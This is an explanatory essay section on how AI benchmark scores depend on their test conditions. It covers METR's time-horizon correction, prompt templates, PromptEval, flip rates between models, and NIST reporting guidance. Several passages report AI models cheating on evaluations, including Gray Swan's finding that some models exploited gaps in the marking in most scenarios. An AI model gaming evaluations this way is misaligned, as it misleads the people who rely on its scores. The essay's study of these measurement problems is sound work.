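### A correction without new runs

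Three months earlier, METR had changed its published horizons without doing new runs or regrading old ones. Its code was supposed to find the curve that best fitted the results, but it also subtracted a penalty of β² from the measure of fit. Steeper curves have a larger β, so the penalty made every curve a little too flat.

Most tasks are shorter than a strong model's horizon. When the penalty flattens the curve, the predicted success rate falls more slowly beyond those tasks, so the curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. For weak models, the penalty tended to shorten the horizon. METR made the penalty negligible on 3 March 2026, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones.

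This change was small compared with the 24-fold range for Sol, but flat curves contribute to both. METR showed how sensitive the slope is by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded in every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes. The new results were strictly better, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on very easy tasks had been flattening the whole curve, and removing them made it steeper. Counting cheating as success can therefore lower a horizon if the cheating occurs on short tasks, so 11.3 and 270 hours aren't strict limits on what Sol's horizon would have been without cheating.

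Part of the problem is the assumed shape of the curve. When METR tried other reasonable shapes, recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 35% and their 80% horizons rose by up to 100%, so the 80% horizon is not a safe replacement. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (October 2026), Fithian dropped the assumption that a task's difficulty for a model rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time humans take, and found that difficulty was nearly constant for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

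### Longer tasks since November

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the updated measurements METR released on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review, the update adds tasks that take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones. In one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and judged none of them useful.

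Longer tasks reduce the need to extend the curve beyond the data, but evaluators still have to decide how to count cheating attempts. That choice matters much more for some current models than for others. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports results from the startup Gray Swan, which measured how often models exploited gaps in the marking across 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. If the models cheated at rates similar to these in a benchmark, the counting rule would hardly affect Astra's score but could account for most of Gemini's.

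## How to report a score with its conditions

METR published three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol and explained the counting rule behind each, so readers can pick the one that suits their purpose. They couldn't do that with a percentage alone. A usable report includes enough detail for someone else to rerun the test and the raw record so that they can count the results differently.

### What to state

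Berriche and colleagues record nine settings for every benchmark they audit: the prompt template, chat format, decoding, token limit, stop sequences, extraction rule, scoring rule, denominator policy and aggregation rule. These settings describe the test but leave out the model's version and provider, and an agent test needs several more settings. The table lists them all.

| Condition | What to state | Can stored outputs show the effect of changing it? |
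|---|---|---|
| Model | Dated snapshot or revision of the weights, and dates of the runs | No |
| Provider | Company or server, and the interface used | No |
| Prompt | Full template, system message, solved examples, order of options | No |
| Sampling | Temperature, top-p, reasoning effort, number of runs, seeds | No, though stored repeats show how much runs vary |
| Agent setup | Tools, scaffold and its version, rules for managing context | No, though transcripts show which tools the agent used |
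| Limits | Tokens, stop sequences, time, memory, processors | No, though cut-off replies and crashes may be visible |
| Marking | Extractor code, or the judge's snapshot and prompt | Yes |
| Denominator policy | Treatment of unreadable, failed and cheating attempts | Yes, if the harness saved every attempt |
| Aggregation | Weights of questions, subjects and runs | Yes, given the mark for each question |

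Stored outputs can also reveal faults that an average hides. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) reran three models on 14 benchmarks from HELM and compared the scores with HELM's published ones question by question. On one reasoning benchmark, the published replies from Pythia, an open model, were empty and had scored zero, while the new replies contained text and scored slightly higher. On another, the two runs had used different questions despite following the same recipe.

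Even a complete list of settings may not be enough to reproduce a score. *SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) ran Qwen2.5-7B through three popular test harnesses with nominally the same settings. On TruthfulQA, the model scored 46.0% in the LM Evaluation Harness, 61.7% in HELM and 67.7% in Inspect AI, the UK AI Security Institute's harness. All three used likelihood scoring, but they compared the likelihoods of different strings, and they may also have drawn different questions. A report should therefore name the version of the harness and link to the exact task code.

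The code also matters because it can contain bugs that change the score. An early version of Li and colleagues' program cut off the end of long prompts, where the question was. After they fixed this and seven other bugs, one score changed by 51 points. The problem would have been visible in the prompts the model actually received, but not in the settings evaluators normally list.

Even the name of a metric can be ambiguous. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. Batzner and colleagues give two perplexities for Llama-2-7B on the same text, 5.47 and 8.79. The model's total prediction error was the same, but one program divided it by the number of tokens and the other by the number of words.

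### Three templates and 200 questions

Suppose a developer announces that Model X scores 80% on a benchmark of 200 questions. The developer had tested the model with three templates, got scores of 78%, 74% and 80%, and published the highest.

Mizrahi and colleagues' remedy is to average over templates. If Yᵢⱼ is 1 when the model answers question j correctly under template i, and 0 otherwise, then with I templates and J questions

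mean score = (1 / IJ) Σᵢ Σⱼ Yᵢⱼ

The model answered 156, 148 and 160 out of 200 questions correctly with the three templates, for a mean of 77.3% and a range of 74% to 80%.

All three templates used the same 200 questions, so the 600 marks are not independent, and the evaluator calculates the sampling interval from the average mark for each question. Suppose the model answered 140 questions correctly under all three templates, 18 under two, 8 under one and 34 under none. The averages for these questions are 1, ⅔, ⅓ and 0 respectively. The 200 averages have a variance of 0.147, so the standard error of the mean is √(0.147 / 200), or 2.7 points, and the 95% interval is 72.0% to 82.6%. Treating the marks as 600 independent results would understate the standard error as 1.7 points.

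| Figure | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, 77.3% | Performance on these questions if each template is equally likely | Any other template |
| Range, 74–80% | Differences between these three templates, plus chance variation between runs | How far a fourth template might fall outside it |
| 95% interval, 72.0–82.6% | The choice of 200 questions from a larger pool of similar ones, and chance in the answers | Other templates, snapshots, providers and marking rules |

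The templates may still differ even though the interval is wider than the range. The interval mostly reflects which questions are in the benchmark, and a hard set of questions would lower all three scores together. The model answered 16 questions correctly under the third template but not the second, and only four correctly under the second but not the third. If the two templates were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.2% of the time. This evidence is slightly weaker because the two templates were picked as the best and worst of three.

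Someone who cares only about these 200 questions needs a narrower interval that covers only the randomness in the model's answers. According to the trade publication ExecutiveGov, NIST's statistical guide AI 800-3 similarly distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy and notes that they require different calculations. NIST illustrates the guide's methods with 22 models and three benchmarks.

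A full report of the invented result could fit in one paragraph:

> We tested the 14 August 2026 snapshot of Model X on 3 September 2026 through the developer's own interface. We used all 200 questions from version 1.2 of the benchmark, with the answer options in their original order. We chose three prompt templates before the test and ran each once at temperature 0. We used no system message, solved examples, tools or stop sequences, and limited each reply to 16,000 tokens. The extractor takes the letter after the last "Answer:". Six of the 600 replies were unreadable and count as wrong. The mean score was 77.3%, with every question and template weighted equally. Scores ranged from 74% to 80% across templates, and the 95% interval for the choice of questions was 72.0% to 82.6%. We did not vary the option order, provider or temperature. The templates, code, replies and marks are attached.

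A reader who prefers to drop the six unreadable replies can calculate a mean of 78.1% from this paragraph alone. The list of what the evaluator didn't vary comes from the "GRID card", a disclosure form that Li and colleagues propose. The list is useful because readers can easily take a narrow range as a sign that nothing else affects the score.

### PromptEval

Three templates are a small sample, but a large sample requires many model calls. Mizrahi and colleagues' data for BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, cover 15 tasks, each with 100 questions and 136 to 188 templates. Running every question with every template for its task therefore takes more than 200,000 calls per model.

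Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, estimate the scores from a small fraction of the answers. Their method, PromptEval, assumes that the chance of a correct answer depends on the template and the question in this way:

P(Yᵢⱼ = 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − βⱼ)))

Here θᵢ is how well template i works for the model, and βⱼ is how hard question j is. If θ is 1, the model has a 73% chance of answering correctly when β is 0 and a 27% chance when β is 2. A better template with θ = 1.5 raises these chances to 82% and 38%. This is a version of the Rasch model, which educational testers use to separate students' ability from the difficulty of the questions.

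The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose which answers to collect, so that every template gets about the same number of questions and every question about the same number of templates.
2. Run the model on those combinations and find the θ and β values that best fit the marks.
3. Estimate each template's score by adding up its observed marks and the predicted chances for its unanswered questions, then dividing by J.
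4. Sort the estimated scores to find the median and other percentiles.

Suppose there are 100 templates and 250 questions, but a budget of only 500 answers, or five questions per template. If one template gets four of its five right, its simple average is 80%, but with so few answers that could easily be 20 points off. If the predicted chances of a correct answer on the other 245 questions add up to 171, PromptEval's estimate is (4 + 171) / 250, or 70%. This can be more accurate than the simple average because answers under other templates show whether those five questions were easy.

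With so few answers, separate estimates of θ for each template are still imprecise. The better versions of PromptEval predict θ from features of the template, such as its punctuation or a numerical summary of its text. On MMLU, Maia Polo and colleagues report accurate percentiles for 100 templates using about 28,000 answers, as many as it takes to run two templates in full, instead of 1.4 million. Estimating the median takes the fewest answers, and extreme percentiles are harder to estimate.

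The formula has no term for a template that helps on some questions and hurts on others, although Sadrieh's results suggest that such templates are common. The gains and losses may largely cancel out in a template's average score, so PromptEval is safer for describing the spread of scores than for predicting individual answers.

To check these estimates against real scores, Maia Polo and colleagues also ran 15 open models on the full MMLU benchmark under all 100 templates. Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first under every template. But within single subjects, most models' scores typically differed by around 10 points between their best and worst templates. A claim about one subject can therefore be unreliable even when a claim about the whole benchmark is solid.

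An evaluator can apply the same idea to a judge's prompt. Maia Polo and colleagues wrote 100 prompts for GPT-4o-mini to judge four models of similar ability on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of open-ended replies. The ranking changed under 36% of the prompts, even though the models' replies stayed the same.

Maia Polo and colleagues interpret the 95th percentile as the score an expert prompt writer could reach, and the 5th as the score for an inexperienced one. This interpretation holds only if the pool contains the kinds of prompts these people write. The MMLU templates came from a grammar of layouts like Sclar and colleagues', so the MMLU percentiles mostly describe the effect of formatting changes. Maia Polo and colleagues leave open how to choose the pool.

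### A standard setup beside the best one

Averaging scores works when the configurations are interchangeable versions of one test. It makes less sense for ARC-AGI-3, because the average wouldn't match any setup that people use. ARC Prize published Astra's two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, separately. The standard score is for comparing models under common conditions, and the best-setup score estimates what a model can do with suitable support.

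A report of the best-setup score should also state how many setups the evaluator tried and what each run cost. The evaluator should choose the setup using different questions from those used for scoring. Model X's 80% doesn't meet this requirement, because the developer used the same 200 questions to choose the template and to calculate the score. Choosing the template on 100 questions and testing it on the other 100 would remove the bias from this overlap, but it would raise the standard error of an 80% score from 2.8 points to 4.0.

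The search also has to be done separately for each model. On CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing published research, Batzner and colleagues compared two scaffolds, Claude Code and CORE-Agent, using two versions of Claude Opus. Claude Code was cheaper with both versions, but its accuracy was considerably higher than CORE-Agent's with one and lower with the other. On CocoaBench, another agent test, GPT-5.4 reached the same accuracy in the Codex and OpenClaw scaffolds, but Codex cost less, so a report without costs would make those two setups look equivalent.

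### Claiming that one model beats another

Readers often care less about the score than about which model is better. In *SafetyRepro*, Li and colleagues propose a test for such claims. The evaluator names a set C of acceptable configurations and runs models A and B under each of them. Let N₊ be the number of configurations in which A scores higher, N₋ the number in which B does, and N₀ the number of ties. The flip rate is

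ρ = min(N₊, N₋) / |C|

where |C| is the number of configurations. If A leads in 30 of 48 configurations, B leads in 15 and three are ties, the flip rate is 15/48, or 31%.

Their proposition is that ρ is zero exactly when no two configurations in C put the models in opposite orders, so a positive ρ means that at least one pair does. This follows from the definition, since the smaller count is zero only if one of the models never leads. A zero still allows ties, so it doesn't guarantee that A scores higher every time. It also applies only to C, and a configuration outside the set could reverse the order.

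Li and colleagues tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-1.5-9B. For written answers, they combined four templates, three numbers of solved examples and three sampling settings. They also used likelihood scoring with the same templates and examples, for a total of 48 configurations on most benchmarks. The table gives the highest flip rate among the three pairs of models.

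| Highest flip rate (%) | All configurations | Written answers only | Likelihood scoring only |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 47.9 | 36.1 | 0 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 43.8 | 25.0 | 8.3 |
| ToxiGen (implicit hate speech) | 35.4 | 36.1 | 41.7 |
| XSTest (needless refusals) | 29.2 | 36.1 | 16.7 |
| CrowS-Pairs (social bias) | 25.0 | not available | 25.0 |

On TruthfulQA, all 12 likelihood configurations ranked the models in the same order. An evaluator could therefore publish that ranking as a result for likelihood scoring, but not for TruthfulQA in general. On XSTest, the configurations produced all six possible orders of the three models.

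Larger models might behave differently. Li and colleagues also ran Qwen2.5-32B under four configurations, two that scored written answers and two that used likelihoods. Its XSTest scores spanned 7 points, compared with 35 for the 7B model, but its TruthfulQA scores spanned 63 points, compared with 49 for the 7B model.

The flip rate doesn't account for the size of a lead. On a 295-question test, a lead of one question counts as much as a lead of 50. Two equally good models would each lead in about half the configurations, so a high flip rate may mean only that the models are close. A flip rate of zero doesn't prove a real difference, because the same questions could happen to favor one model and give it a small lead under every configuration.

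Requiring a flip rate of zero also becomes stricter as the set of configurations grows, because once two disagree, adding more can never restore agreement. In Parupudi's grid, qwen3-4b outscored qwen3-32b under just one of 26 configurations, which would be enough to block any claim that the larger model is better. It seems more informative to publish the three counts along with the size of the leads and their sampling intervals. For example, "A led in 25 of 26 configurations, by a median of six points" gives readers much more information than "not established".

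### Shared formats and official guidance

*Every Eval Ever* is an attempt to make such reports machine-readable. It stores each run as a file with the source of the result, the model and how the evaluator accessed it, the generation settings, and the scores with their units and whether higher or lower is better. A second, optional file holds the prompts, replies and marks for each question. Converters translate logs from HELM, the LM Evaluation Harness and Inspect AI, so evaluators who use these tools don't have to enter everything by hand. Berriche and colleagues have published their audit results in this format.

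By 4 May 2026, the collection had over 200,000 results covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. It keeps conflicting results side by side, including LLaMA-65B's MMLU scores of 63.7 and 48.8, so that users can look in the settings for the cause of the difference. It also accepts incomplete records, which lets Batzner and colleagues include old results but means a valid file may lack the test conditions a reader needs.

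Many result files omit the settings used to run the test. The results come from 31 reporting formats. Averaged over those formats, only 23% of records give the temperature, 23% the token limit and 27% the provider or other platform that ran the model. When every result counts equally, the platform is missing or unknown for 98%. The collection mixes papers, leaderboards and logs, and some details may have been lost in conversion, so these figures don't measure how often developers disclose their settings. There seems to be no count of that.

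The US government's guidance on automated benchmark evaluations is voluntary and still appears to be a draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the initial public draft of AI 800-2 on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The draft covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The NIST centre that wrote it, formerly CAISI, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

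According to *Agents IA : le NIST impose ses premiers standards de sécurité* (2026), a post on the French-language security blog DCOD, the draft stresses documenting settings such as temperature and reasoning effort, and gives the example of limiting an agent to 500,000 weighted tokens of input and output. The international guidance from NAAIMES, published in July 2026, doesn't cover how to interpret results. For agent tests, it refers readers to AI 800-2, among other documents.

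### Objections

Cost can justify testing fewer configurations, but not leaving out the details of those tested. Recording the snapshot, temperature and denominator policy takes little effort. Repeated runs are expensive, and Epoch AI used four per provider on GPQA-Diamond to save money, although evaluators usually average 8 to 32. An evaluator who can afford only one pass through the questions can give each question a randomly chosen template. This estimates the mean score across templates, but gives only a rough idea of the spread. Sharing results also saves money. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating the runs in their collection would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, before counting the higher cost of agent tests.

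Choosing the set of configurations takes judgement, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could game their disclosure form by picking a set that flatters its model. For their own test, they fixed the rules in advance and recorded a source for every setting. They also separated common defaults from less established choices, such as a temperature of 0.7. Using only the defaults reduced the number of possible orders on XSTest from six to five. Readers who disagree with such a boundary can check whether it changes the conclusion. For high-stakes comparisons, someone other than the developer should choose the set.

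Companies may have good reasons to keep some details secret. A hidden system message might be commercially valuable, and publishing a private benchmark's prompts would let developers train on them. Scale AI, which built a chemistry benchmark with NIST, told FedScoop that models overfit to widely distributed tests. But these are not reasons to withhold the number of runs, the treatment of unreadable replies or the existence of a hidden system message. An evaluator with private questions can still publish each question's mark without identifying the question, and let an outside auditor inspect the replies. When the questions are public, full release is practical even on a large scale. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) released the outputs and marks of 53 models on 56 benchmarks.

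The hardest objection to answer is that a standard setup can suit some models better than others. Giving every model the same prompt, scaffold and eight-token reply handicaps a model that needs to reason first. An evaluator could instead fix a shared budget, like the token limit in NIST's draft, and let each developer choose a setup within it. This removes that source of unfairness, but developers with more staff can tune their setups more carefully, and a token limit favours models that write concisely. Publishing both kinds of score shows how much a model gains from its developer's setup, but it doesn't produce a single fair ranking. A buyer still has to decide which setup is closer to the one they will use.
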